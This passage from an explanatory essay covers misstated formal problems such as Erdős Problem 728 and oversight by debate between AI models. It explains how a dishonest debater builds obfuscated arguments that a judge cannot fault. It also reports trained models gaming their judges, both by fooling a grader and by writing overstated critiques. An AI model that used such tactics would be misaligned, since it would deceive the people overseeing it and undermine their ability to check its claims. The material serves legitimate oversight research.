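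Such numbers exist and are easy to find. Setting a and b equal to n makes both products n! × n!, so one divides the other. The gap is n, which exceeds C log n once n is large enough. If C is 4, n = 10 is enough, because 4 log 10 is about 9.2. The condition on a and b also holds for any ε below 1. Every step of this solution is correct, but it is very unlikely to be what Erdős wanted to know.

The published wording had left out an upper limit on the gap. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a corrected version in Lean, requires a solution for every small enough ε and every pair of numbers C and C′ with C′ larger than C. The gap must lie between C log n and C′ log n. If C is 1 and C′ is 2, setting a = b = n never works, because the gap is then n, which is always more than 2 log n. But n = 6, a = 5 and b = 3 works. 5! × 3! = 720 divides 6! × 2! = 1,440, and the gap is 5 + 3 − 6 = 2, which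 lies between log 6, about 1.8, and 2 log 6, about 3.6.

The upper limit still allows some trivial solutions. If ε is 0.01, C is 1 and C′ is 2, we can take a = n = 100 and b = 6. Both products are then 100! × 6!, and the gap of 6 lies between 4.6 and 9.2. This method doesn't settle the corrected problem, because it fails for other values. If C′ is 0.1, for example, b would have to be larger than 0.01n and smaller than 0.1 log n, and no positive whole number satisfies both conditions.

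*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) states a theorem that excludes the trick altogether by also requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n. The theorem gives infinitely many solutions for each choice of the constants with ε below ½. There was thus more than one reasonable way to repair the omission, and the published wording did not determine which was right.

The real proof takes more work. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is the gap. The question is then whether one binomial coefficient, "m + k choose k", divides another, "2m choose m". In the solution above, m is 3 and k is 2, so the coefficients are 10 and 20, and the first divides the second. Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times a prime p divides "2m choose m" equals the number of carries when someone adds m to itself in base p. Primes larger than 2k cause no difficulty. The proof shows that some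 m produces enough carries for every prime up to 2k, while none of the k numbers after m is divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime.

Sothanaphan also describes how people settled the wording of the problem. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a machine-checked proof. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied the informal argument, and Harmonic's system Aristotle had translated it into Lean. But the website's statement of the problem was vague, and it wasn't clear whether Barreto's version was the one Erdős had in mind. People on the website's forum pointed this out, agreed on what the problem should be, and decided that the proof was only a partial result. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. Aristotle produced a second proof on 6 January.

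Lean would have accepted the first proof whatever Erdős had meant. People noticed the difficulty by comparing the statement with what a mathematician would plausibly want to know. Some evidence came from an earlier result, in which Erdős showed that if a! × b! divides n! alone, the gap can't exceed a fixed multiple of log n. It was natural for him to ask next about gaps of about that size. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him what he meant, and Google DeepMind says only that the result appears to answer the question in the spirit he intended.

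A defender of the reduction can describe the case as a single false premise, "the published statement says what Erdős meant". But like the associated conditional, this premise can be supplied in every case, so it doesn't help anyone find the missing condition. The informative version, "Erdős cared about gaps far larger than log n", is probably false, but someone could write it only after realising that the size of the gap mattered.

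Sothanaphan describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by an AI system on its own, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls it minor and says that known methods were enough to solve it.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures project collects mathematical problems written in Lean. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper describing the project, reports 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Contributors have corrected 291 *misformalizations*, statements that did not faithfully express the intended mathematics.

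| Where the fault arose | Type | Cases | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into Lean | Syntactic | 9 | Lean grouped the symbols differently from what the writer expected |
| Translation into Lean | Semantic | 103 | A number or operation behaves differently in Lean |
| Translation into Lean | Misrepresentation | 140 | The writer misstated the source, for example by omitting a condition |
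| Details missing from the source | Implicit conventions | 23 | The source relied on conventions that experts take for granted |
| The source itself | Reporting | 15 | The wording changed as people repeated it |
| The source itself | Mathematical | 1 | The original wording was wrong |

The one mathematical error is Problem 728. A typical semantic error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its highest power are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfied the definition. The author had to limit the definition to coefficients up to the highest power.

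Translation errors account for 87 percent of the corrections. A reviewer can often find these by comparing the Lean statement with the original. When the source itself is wrong, the two texts agree, so the reviewer has to compare both with the intended meaning. *Formal Conjectures* notes that errors in the source are harder to fix for someone who knows Lean but not the mathematical field. They may also be harder to notice, in which case they are more common than the 16 known cases suggest.

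The 291 corrections also don't show how many faults remain. After releasing a fixed set of 100 statements, the project's researchers checked all of them and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven differed slightly from the intended problem but were at least as difficult, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim. Only the last three could let a system earn credit without proving what the source claimed. The set contained solved problems, textbook exercises and small tests, so open conjectures may have a different error rate.

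A human reviewer who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics checks every contribution for these mistakes, increasingly with help from language models that compare it with the source. Contributors also test definitions by adding simple statements whose answers they know. Sometimes writing a problem in Lean reveals that the original was incomplete. For example, the wording of Erdős Problem 978 turned out to need several extra conditions.

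AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection. People who inspect its results mostly find faulty statements. One was a draft of Erdős Problem 918, which is about colouring an infinite network so that no two connected points share a colour. The draft required every part of a certain size to need exactly a countably infinite number of colours, whereas the requirement in one of the original papers was *at most* that many. Under the draft wording, deleting all the connections in one such part left it needing only one colour, so the answer was immediately no. Commenters on Bloom's website noticed this trivial solution, and AlphaProof found another for the version in which a part has to keep its connections.

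The search for a hidden assumption begins when AlphaProof finds a proof too easily. This step doesn't require knowing what Erdős meant. A person then works out which condition is missing. The method works only when the fault makes the statement easier to prove or refute, and seven of the faulty statements in the check were at least as difficult as the intended ones. An easy proof isn't conclusive either, because some open problems really are easy.

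Writing statements in advance is another safeguard. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps. A formal proof confirmed the counterexample against a statement already in the collection, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to fit the result, though it could still have been wrong for other reasons.

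### Correct answers to unintended problems

The largest count of such mistakes comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. In December 2025 they gave 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website listed as open to Aletheia, a research system built on Google's Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and a built-in checker judged 212 of them potentially correct. Human mathematicians then graded these. They set aside 12 as ambiguous, partly because some questions were open-ended, and gave a definite verdict on the other 200:

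| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5 percent |
| Correct, but missed the intended problem | 50 | 25 percent |
| Correct and addressed the intended problem | 13 | 6.5 percent |

Of the 63 mathematically correct answers, 50 (79 percent) did not address the problem Erdős intended. Aletheia's checker had accepted all 50. Most of the misunderstandings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. Bloom's website explains which meanings it uses, but Feng and colleagues had not given Aletheia those explanations. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had omitted or misstated something.

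The share can be this high even if most of the problems were sound, because a misread problem is often much easier than the real one and so more likely to be answered correctly. Suppose a system misreads 10 percent of problems and solves half of those, but solves only 2 percent of the problems it reads correctly. About 74 percent of its correct answers would then be to misread problems. A correct answer to a problem that has long been open is therefore a reason to reread the problem.

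Human mathematicians caught the mistakes, but not easily. Most of the initial graders were not experts in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to reduce the 212 answers to 27 candidates. Specialists on the team then examined these closely and consulted outside experts. The longest and hardest part was checking whether a solution already existed in the literature and whether the candidate answer addressed the intended problem. Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification can't help with either question.

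In one case, nothing in the answer showed that the problem had been misstated. Erdős Problem 75 asks whether there is an infinite network that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity, even though every large finite part of it contains a big set of unconnected points. Aletheia gave a correct answer, and the problem was not trivial. The website had copied the wording accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős. But outside experts told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem there, although he had stated it correctly in two other papers.

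The missing condition was that the network have only ℵ₁ points. Another of Google DeepMind's models had solved a stronger form of the misstated problem, but the version of that solution in the paper uses a network with more than ℵ₁ points, so it fails the condition. A reviewer who checked the proof and compared the problem with its cited source would have found nothing wrong. To notice the omission, they would have needed to know the subject or to have read one of the other papers.

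An answer to the intended problem may still not be new. Of the 13 that passed, nine already had solutions in the literature. The other four appeared to be new, at least in part, but the team's experts did not think any of them deserved a research paper on its own. Feng and colleagues concluded that these problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

The intended problem may not exist. Part of Erdős Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several meanings for infinite sets of whole numbers. In a study that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an AI system proved the claim for upper density and disproved it for exact density, while the version for lower density remains open. If Erdős had a particular meaning in mind, a claim about which one he meant is true or false, even if nobody can now check it. If he had not decided, "the meaning Erdős intended" refers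 to nothing, and no formal statement can match it.

When Bloom came across problems like this while choosing his 68 problems, he picked the reading he thought best captured the spirit of the question, usually the hardest one. Lean can check a proof of the version he picked. A reviewer who prefers another reading can argue that Bloom's is less interesting, but may be unable to point to a false statement.

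## How hard is it to find a false step that is known to be there?

Finding one false step among 1,000 can take ten questions if someone can tell which half of the remaining steps contains it each time, or hundreds of checks if no one can. Suppose a reviewer knows that exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false, but has time to check only 50. A random selection of 50 has a 5 percent chance of including the false step. Reading in order until the false step turns up would take about 500 checks on average.

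Now suppose a helper can say which half of the steps contains the flaw. One question leaves 500 steps, the next leaves 250, and after ten questions only one is left. Programmers often find bugs this way. If a program worked 1,000 changes ago and fails now, they run the version from 500 changes ago. If that version works, a later change introduced the bug. They don't have to read the first 500 changes, because running the program tests all of them at once.

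Few arguments come with a test like this, and the helper also has to be reliable. A helper who is right 90 percent of the time on each question leads the reviewer to the false step only about 35 percent of the time, and one who guesses does so about once in 1,000 attempts. More exactly, then, the search reply is that writing out every step may make each one easy to check, but the reviewer still learns nothing about a group of steps they haven't read. A hidden assumption is even harder to find, because the false statement isn't among the 1,000 steps.

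### Debates between two models

AI researchers have studied this problem because they hope to use models to search arguments that are too long for people to read. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI safety via debate*, in which two models argue about the answer to a question and a person decides who won. One model divides its argument into smaller claims, the other chooses a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can check. Developers train the models to win. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, the researcher Beth Barnes described two models that disagree about where someone should go on holiday. The first objects that the person's passport won't be ready in time for the second model's destination. The second replies that faster passport service costs less than the more expensive flight to the first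 model's destination. The judge only has to compare two prices, even if the full case for each destination is very long.

With 1,000 steps and two claims in each round, the debaters reach a single step after ten rounds. If the critic could have found any flaw but ended up disputing a true step, the judge has reason to trust the 999 steps that nobody read.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited time could use such debates to settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to include questions whose full justification would be too long to write out. Their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power and so always knew which half contained the flaw.

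### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate with people in place of the models. The debaters knew a fair amount of physics and argued about physics problems, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers who knew less physics. The researchers accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

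Barnes and Christiano changed the rules whenever they noticed an unfair way for the dishonest debater to win. For example, some dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the new rules made both sides state definite claims. But they had no fix for one tactic. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. The honest debater knows for other reasons that the conclusion is wrong, but can only say that each step has a small chance of being false.

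Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have found the primes, but it is easy to show that they exist. The same method works for small numbers such as 91. If N is an odd prime, dividing 2ᴺ⁻¹ by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, so 91 is not prime. This shows that 91 has smaller factors without revealing that they are 7 and 13.

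The dishonest debater wants to show that RSA-2048 has no prime factors apart from itself, and offers two claims about some number X:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim is false, and the honest debater could always pick a false one by comparing X with the square root of RSA-2048. One of the two primes is below the square root and the other is above it. If X is below the square root, the larger prime makes the second claim false, and if X is above the square root, the smaller prime makes the first claim false. Barnes and Christiano say that the honest debater could not reliably tell which claim is false without being able to factor RSA-2048, which is therefore not quite right as stated.

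The dishonest debater can fix this by choosing X below the square root and limiting the second claim to numbers between X and the square root. Checking up to the square root is enough, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Now exactly one claim is false, and the honest debater has to guess which. The dishonest debater divides the chosen range in two again, and after about 1,000 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge can test by division. If the honest debater guesses wrong in any round, that number doesn't divide RSA-2048, and the judge finds that the dishonest debater's claim about it was true.

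Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a debate. The honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime, so the failure to find the factor means little. Their physics arguments had no such obvious warning sign. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. But they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the errors, so someone else might have been able to find them.

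#### How to build one

To defend a wrong answer, the debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim must be strong enough to support the answer and must sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends each part in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something that happens to be true or has collected several false claims that the rules allow them to assume. With enough of these claims, a wrong answer is easy to defend.

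Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false and both debaters think A has an even chance of being true. The argument is "A; if A, then F; therefore F". If A is true, the conditional is false, because F is false. If A is false, the conditional counts as true. So exactly one premise is false, but neither debater knows which.

The dishonest debater can now choose another even-chance statement, B, and replace A with the two premises "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A". The debater can split "if A, then F" the same way, using a third even-chance statement, C. Exactly one of the four resulting premises is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 premises, and still only one is false.

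The premise "if A, then F" is the associated conditional of the argument from A to F, so the device behind the reduction here produces an argument whose false premise nobody can locate. The argument is valid, has no hidden assumption, and its single false premise is explicitly stated. The reduction holds for this argument but doesn't help the honest debater at all.

#### Which arguments can a judge trust?

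An obfuscated argument can look much like an honest one to the judge, because almost all of its steps are true. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one of 1,000 steps is false, then checks 50 at random and finds no mistake. The judge should still think there is a 49 percent chance that the argument contains a false step.

Rejecting all long arguments would mean rejecting honest ones too. Two of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined each had about 30 claims before they were half written out. The debaters' largest disagreement on the final claims was about 100 percent confidence versus 96 percent. Differences this small can still decide the answer, because small doubts about 30 claims add up.

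Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if checking it at random would expose a flaw. Random checks can do this if the argument is short, or if it would still be correct unless many of its steps were false. For example, if at least 50 of the 1,000 steps would have to be false to overturn the conclusion, then 50 random checks have about a 93 percent chance of finding a false one.

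They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments like these. An expert may have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check. The proof about PSPACE is also much less encouraging if the debaters have limited computing power, because the judge can then trust only answers to problems in a class called MA. For these problems, one debater can write out a complete proof of manageable length, and a checker can test it using random numbers.

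### A question about the whole argument

The rules already included a version of the reduction. Barnes and Christiano had noticed that a dishonest debater could make a set of true claims that were misleading as a whole. The honest debater had to choose one claim to dispute, but none of them was false. They therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better, given the claims made so far. The honest debater could dispute the dishonest debater's response to this question and explain in the next round why the claims were misleading.

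Suppose one debater defends the report on the 1,000 prompts with two true claims, one about the test rate and one about the limit in use. Like the associated conditional, the added question lets the opponent dispute the step from these claims to the conclusion that the model is safe to release. Denying that step is uninformative on its own, but in a debate the opponent then has to support the denial, for example by pointing out that the prompts are all short questions in English.

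This rule works when the honest debater knows that the fault lies in the step from the claims to the conclusion, and can explain why. An obfuscated argument has no fault in that step. If RSA-2048 had no prime factor below X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048, it would be prime. The honest debater has to accept that the two claims support the answer, and cannot tell which of them is false. The added question comes up again in each later round, but the claims support the disputed claim there too.

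A reader of *Debate update* suggested asking instead whether the whole argument is of a kind in which an equally competent expert couldn't find a flaw. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might not be able to justify the answer. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will be messier than another, without having an argument that would convince a layperson. The judge then still has to choose between two people who each claim that the other's argument contains an error somewhere.

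The added question also has a practical advantage over a simple test of truth. Because it is about which answer is better, the debaters don't have to decide whether "The King of France is bald" is false or, as Strawson thought, neither true nor false.

### Replacing a location with a probability

The simplest way to avoid obfuscation is to write out every step of the reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a debate in which one model does this, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can win by reading the whole text, which takes only slightly more work than the original reasoning.

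But a single step for a model may need a long explanation before a person can judge it. If each of 1,000 steps expands into 1,000 smaller ones, the full text has a million steps. The debaters could avoid writing most of them by expanding only the disputed step, for a total of 2,000 steps. The critic would then have to know which of the original 1,000 steps to dispute, and an obfuscated argument makes that impossible.

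The same post considers a way for the critic to test whether the other debater is bluffing. The critic multiplies two large primes and asks a fresh copy of the other debater whether the product has a factor in a certain range. The critic knows the answer, so it can prove the copy wrong if the copy falsely claims that there is no factor. If the copy admits that it doesn't know, this suggests that the original debater didn't know about RSA-2048 either. The method requires the critic to make new problems that have known answers and are just like the disputed one. For some problems this is too hard, and the researchers do not know how to define "just like" in a useful way.

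*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, divides the argument into claims. The other, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too low or too high, and they repeat the process with that claim. In each round, the prover gains points by correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will change. At the end, the judge checks the last claim directly. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

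Suppose the prover divides an obfuscated argument of 1,000 steps into ten parts, divides one of those parts into ten, and then divides one of the smaller parts into ten single steps. The estimator knows that one step is false but not where it is. In the first round, it says that exactly one of the ten parts contains a false step and gives each part a 10 percent chance of being the one. After the third round, it gives each remaining step a 99.9 percent chance of being true. If the prover says that this estimate is too low, the prover gains 0.001 points when the step is true and loses 0.999 points in the one case in 1,000 when it is false, so on average the prover gains nothing.

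The estimator can be almost sure that each step is true and still be certain that one is false, like the author in the preface paradox. Under the older rules, the same critic would have had to pick one step, and would nearly always have picked a true one and lost.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for each side. An honest prover who can answer every claim correctly, and whose argument meets a condition called stability, earns at least a certain number of points on average against any estimator. For any strategy the prover chooses, the estimator has a strategy that limits the prover's average score to roughly that number multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover who often lies will therefore earn less than an honest one. The second guarantee holds even if the argument is obfuscated.

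These guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof also constructs the estimator's strategy by a procedure that requires the right answers, so nobody can carry it out in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar strategy. The strategy needs only limited extra computing power, but the limit includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

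The stability condition excludes arguments whose conclusions are too sensitive to errors in individual claims. In a *ρ-stable* argument, if each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supportive studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost majority support, so the claim that most studies support it is ρ-stable with ρ = 4.

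The safety team could make its argument more stable by using three tests instead of one. Suppose each test has a 10 percent chance of misleading the team. If the conclusion depends on all three being right, ρ is 3 and the chance of error could be as high as 30 percent. If any two being right is enough, ρ is 1.5 and the chance of error is at most 15 percent, even if the tests tend to fail together.

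An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps gains little from the new rules. If the prover divides it in half ten times, ρ is 2 in every round. The number of debates needed to give a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ raised to the number of rounds, which here is 2^10, or 1,024, about the number of steps. Developers could set the rules for a smaller ρ, but the estimator could then defeat honest arguments of this kind by slightly lowering the probabilities of many claims.

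The main objection to the method is that some honest provers will know only an unstable argument and will lose although they are right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these losses because their rules can't distinguish between true and false arguments that are unstable. They have therefore not solved the problem as Barnes and Christiano posed it, which was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, likewise describes the earlier result as limited to problems that debaters can divide in a sufficiently stable way.

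Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and keep prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Someone would still have to check that the Lean statement expresses the intended claim, as Erdős Problem 728 showed.

In an earlier version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem was wrong because they defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others. Three researchers who are now co-authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each claim taken separately.

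### Experiments with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They used questions about long passages of text and started with a model of 1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models checked the final claims in place of a human judge. The training did not work, as the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 percent and the prover barely changed its behaviour. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters also showed no clear improvement.

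Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and what models can learn by gradual training, and they argue that it isn't merely a matter of scale. Their evidence is weak. In the debate they print, the prover's claims were largely unrelated to each other and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout, which could mean that the model was too small for the task. They list model size among the limitations themselves. They also used short debates without deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the method can handle obfuscation.

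A simpler form of debate has worked better. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved a mathematics problem, a second criticised the solution, and a third judged whether it was correct. Without a critic, the first model learned to fool the judge. Its scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and with the correct answers.

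The critic also learned to fool the judge. It pointed out specific mistakes, but it also wrote in capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. In early experiments, accuracy collapsed unless the researchers limited the length of the criticism, and they worry that this limit could also prevent the critic from explaining subtle errors. This was not a test of obfuscated arguments, because the problems came from mathematics competitions and the critic could read each solution in full.

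The judge's ability matters as well, because a critic who can locate a flaw is not enough if the judge can't check it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single model on tasks in code, logic and mathematics. Debate led to better judgements only when the weaker model acting as judge was above a certain level of ability.

### When a flaw has no short proof

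Finding a prime factor of RSA-2048 is extremely hard, but anyone who had one could easily refute the claim that no such factor exists. Dividing by it would convince the judge in less than a second. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, and *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a proof.

A small change to a problem can make it much harder. There are fast methods for finding the shortest route between two places on a road map. But suppose a planner claims that every route between them that passes no junction twice is at most 100 kilometres long. A reviewer could refute this by giving one longer route and adding up the distances, but no fast method is known for finding such a route on every map. Most computer scientists also believe that some true claims of this kind have no short proof.

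The claim "No better plan exists" can be even harder to refute. If plans are easy to compare, one better plan refutes it. But whether a plan is better may depend on how it would work for every user or against every possible attack. To show that the safety team should have trained its model on long conversations, a reviewer would have to show what that training would have done across a huge number of conversations that never took place. The team's claim could therefore be false even if no one could give a short proof that it is.

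| Claim | What would prove it false | What would prove it true |
|---|---|---|
| "The four counts add up to 5." | Adding them up | Adding them up |
| "This number has no prime factor between X and its square root." | A factor in that range, which may be very hard to find | A full list of its prime factors, which may be just as hard to find |
| "No route without repeated junctions is longer than 100 kilometres." | One longer route, which may be hard to find | Possibly nothing short |
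| "No plan would work better for every user." | Possibly nothing short | Possibly nothing short |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main results cover problems in which a correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone can check in a reasonable time with the help of human judgement. The first two claims in the table fit this description, but the last two may not. A reviewer who thinks a team has chosen the wrong problem may therefore be right but have nothing a judge could quickly check.

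In practice, a poor plan may still be easier to criticise than an obfuscated argument, because the critic only has to find a clearly better alternative, which need not be the best one. In a discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one of the researchers pointed out that when the task is to find the best example of something, a critic with more time can often produce a better one. The researchers could give each side extra time in turn and see whether the verdict changes. Extra time doesn't help with RSA-2048, because a critic who has ruled out half of the possible factors still has nothing to show the judge.

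## Does writing assumptions down make the false one easier to find?

Writing an argument out more fully can make a false statement much easier to find, as long as the text includes that statement. Researchers can test this by changing the text while keeping the same reviewer. If the reviewer then catches more flaws, the difficulty came at least partly from the original text, not only from the reviewer's search.

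### Proofs that need only a few random checks

Editors of mathematical journals receive many long proofs that turn out to be wrong. Even when a reviewer suspects a mistake, finding one can take a lot of work. Radhakrishnan and Sudan (2006), in *On Dinur's Proof of the PCP Theorem*, argue that this difficulty comes from how people write proofs. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which dates from the early 1990s, shows that another format avoids the problem.

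The theorem covers claims in NP, which have proofs that are quick to check whenever they are true. An author writes the proof in a special format as a string of bits (zeros and ones). A program called the *verifier* then chooses a few positions at random and reads only the bits there. In the version of the theorem that Dinur (2007), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, states, there are two guarantees:

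- If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier always accepts.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts any supposed proof at most half the time.

The number of bits the verifier reads does not grow with the length of the proof. Radhakrishnan and Sudan report that one early verifier needed about a million bits. Later work reduced this to three, if the verifier may accept false claims very slightly more than half the time. Repeating the three-bit check 20 times would let a false claim through about once in a million attempts. By comparison, a reviewer who checks 50 of 1,000 ordinary steps at random misses a single false step 95 percent of the time.

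Dinur's proof of the theorem shows how to make a single error affect many checks. Suppose someone claims to have coloured the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. No such colouring exists, but theirs breaks the rule at only one of the network's 1,000 links. A verifier that checks one link at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error.

Dinur replaces the network with a larger one, in which each node's label lists colours for all the nodes within a few steps of it. Each check compares the labels at the two ends of a short walk to see whether they agree and whether they break the rule anywhere. One bad link now makes every check that involves its surroundings fail. Further adjustments keep the labels short. Each repetition of the whole procedure at least doubles the share of checks that must fail, until that share reaches a level that does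 not depend on the size of the network. The verifier can then reach the required one half by making several checks.

Dinur writes that in this format a proof "must be erroneous in many places when attempting to prove a falsity". So the number of false statements depends on the format as well as on the claim, and a different format can reduce it to one. Radhakrishnan and Sudan give an example, which they credit to Joe Kilian. Suppose the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof of at most 10,000 pages if it is true. A computer can then quickly calculate three whole numbers, N, L and U, such that the conjecture is true exactly when N has a divisor between L and U. The three numbers might fill a million pages, but a proof is now just one such divisor, which anyone can check by division.

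The only possible error in a supposed proof in Kilian's format is a number that does not divide N or is outside the range. This error is as local as a defender of the reduction could want, but finding it doesn't show which mathematical idea failed. The PCP format has a similar drawback, because the few bits that make the verifier reject a proof need not correspond to any line of the original. Both formats make it easier to detect that a proof is wrong, but they don't help locate the mistake in the reasoning.

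The second guarantee also applies only to false claims, so the verifier might accept a faulty proof of a true claim. In the comparison with ordinary proofs, the amount of reading is roughly the same but the method differs, because the verifier's rules work only on proofs in its own format.

### Labels that let neighbours check a whole network

In a related paper, *Locally Checkable Proofs*, Göös and Suomela (2011) studied what computers in a network can verify about the whole network when each has access only to the part around it and is given a label. Each computer reads the labels within a fixed distance and either accepts or rejects. If a claim about the network is true, some set of labels must make every computer accept. If the claim is false, at least one computer must reject, whatever the labels are.

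Suppose the computers form a ring, and the claim is that two colours are enough to give neighbours different colours. This is true for a ring of 10 and false for a ring of 11. Without labels, no computer can determine which kind of ring it is in, because each has access to only a short stretch of it. A one-bit label on each computer, red or blue, solves the problem. The labels can alternate around the ring of 10, but any labelling of the ring of 11 gives at least two neighbours the same colour, and they raise an alarm.

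The ring's odd length is a property of the whole, but alternating the labels makes it appear as a clash between two neighbours, much as the reduction turns a global structural flaw into a local error. The clash could fall between any two neighbours, depending on where the alternation starts. Nothing is wrong with the pair that clashes, and relabelling either computer only moves the clash along the ring.

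Other claims need much longer labels:

| Claim about a connected network of n nodes | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| Every node has an even number of links | None |
| Two colours are enough | 1 |
| Three colours are enough | 2 |
| Two colours are not enough | About log n |
| Three colours are not enough | At least about n²/log n |

The last figure is close to the worst possible, because a label of about n² bits can contain a map of the entire network, from which each node can compute the answer. Doubling the number of nodes nearly quadruples the length of the labels. *Locally Checkable Proofs in Distributed Computing* (2016), the journal version of the paper, gives the same bounds.

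The labels may have to be long because the two halves of a network can meet at only about log n nodes. *Reductions in local certification* (2025) recounts the argument. Each half contains a pattern that takes about n² bits to describe, and whether three colours are enough depends on how the two patterns compare. The labels on the nodes where the halves meet must therefore carry about n² bits between them. If they carried far fewer, two different networks could have the same labels there. Connecting half of one to half of the other could then produce a network that three colours are enough for, although every node would still accept the claim that they are not. The same paper shows that labels of at least about n/log n bits are necessary even when no node has more than four links.

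A single colouring can show that three colours are enough, but labels that show three colours are not enough have to rule out every colouring. A team that claims no better plan exists has a similar problem, and these results suggest that some such claims may be hard to check in pieces however carefully the team writes them out. The PCP theorem probably does not help, because most computer scientists believe that "three colours are not enough" is not an NP claim.

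Both results assume that somebody has stated the claim in full. The PCP verifier receives the claim along with the proof, and every computer in the network checks a property specified in advance. Suppose someone translates the report on the 1,000 prompts into formal logic and claims that "the model is safe to release" follows from the test rate and the company's limit. This claim is false because the assumption about test and use is missing. Repeated checks would expose any supposed proof of it, but nearly every informal argument would fail in the same way, and the failure would not show what was missing. The team could add the assumption, or merely the associated conditional, and the verifier would accept the new proof. The verifier takes the premises as given, so it never compares the prompts with real conversations.

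### Linking each step to its premises

Most reviewers work with ordinary prose or worked solutions, and researchers have tried making these easier to check. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) linked each step of a solution to its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps needed to check it. They then asked whether models were better at finding errors when they saw a step with only its premises or with everything before it.

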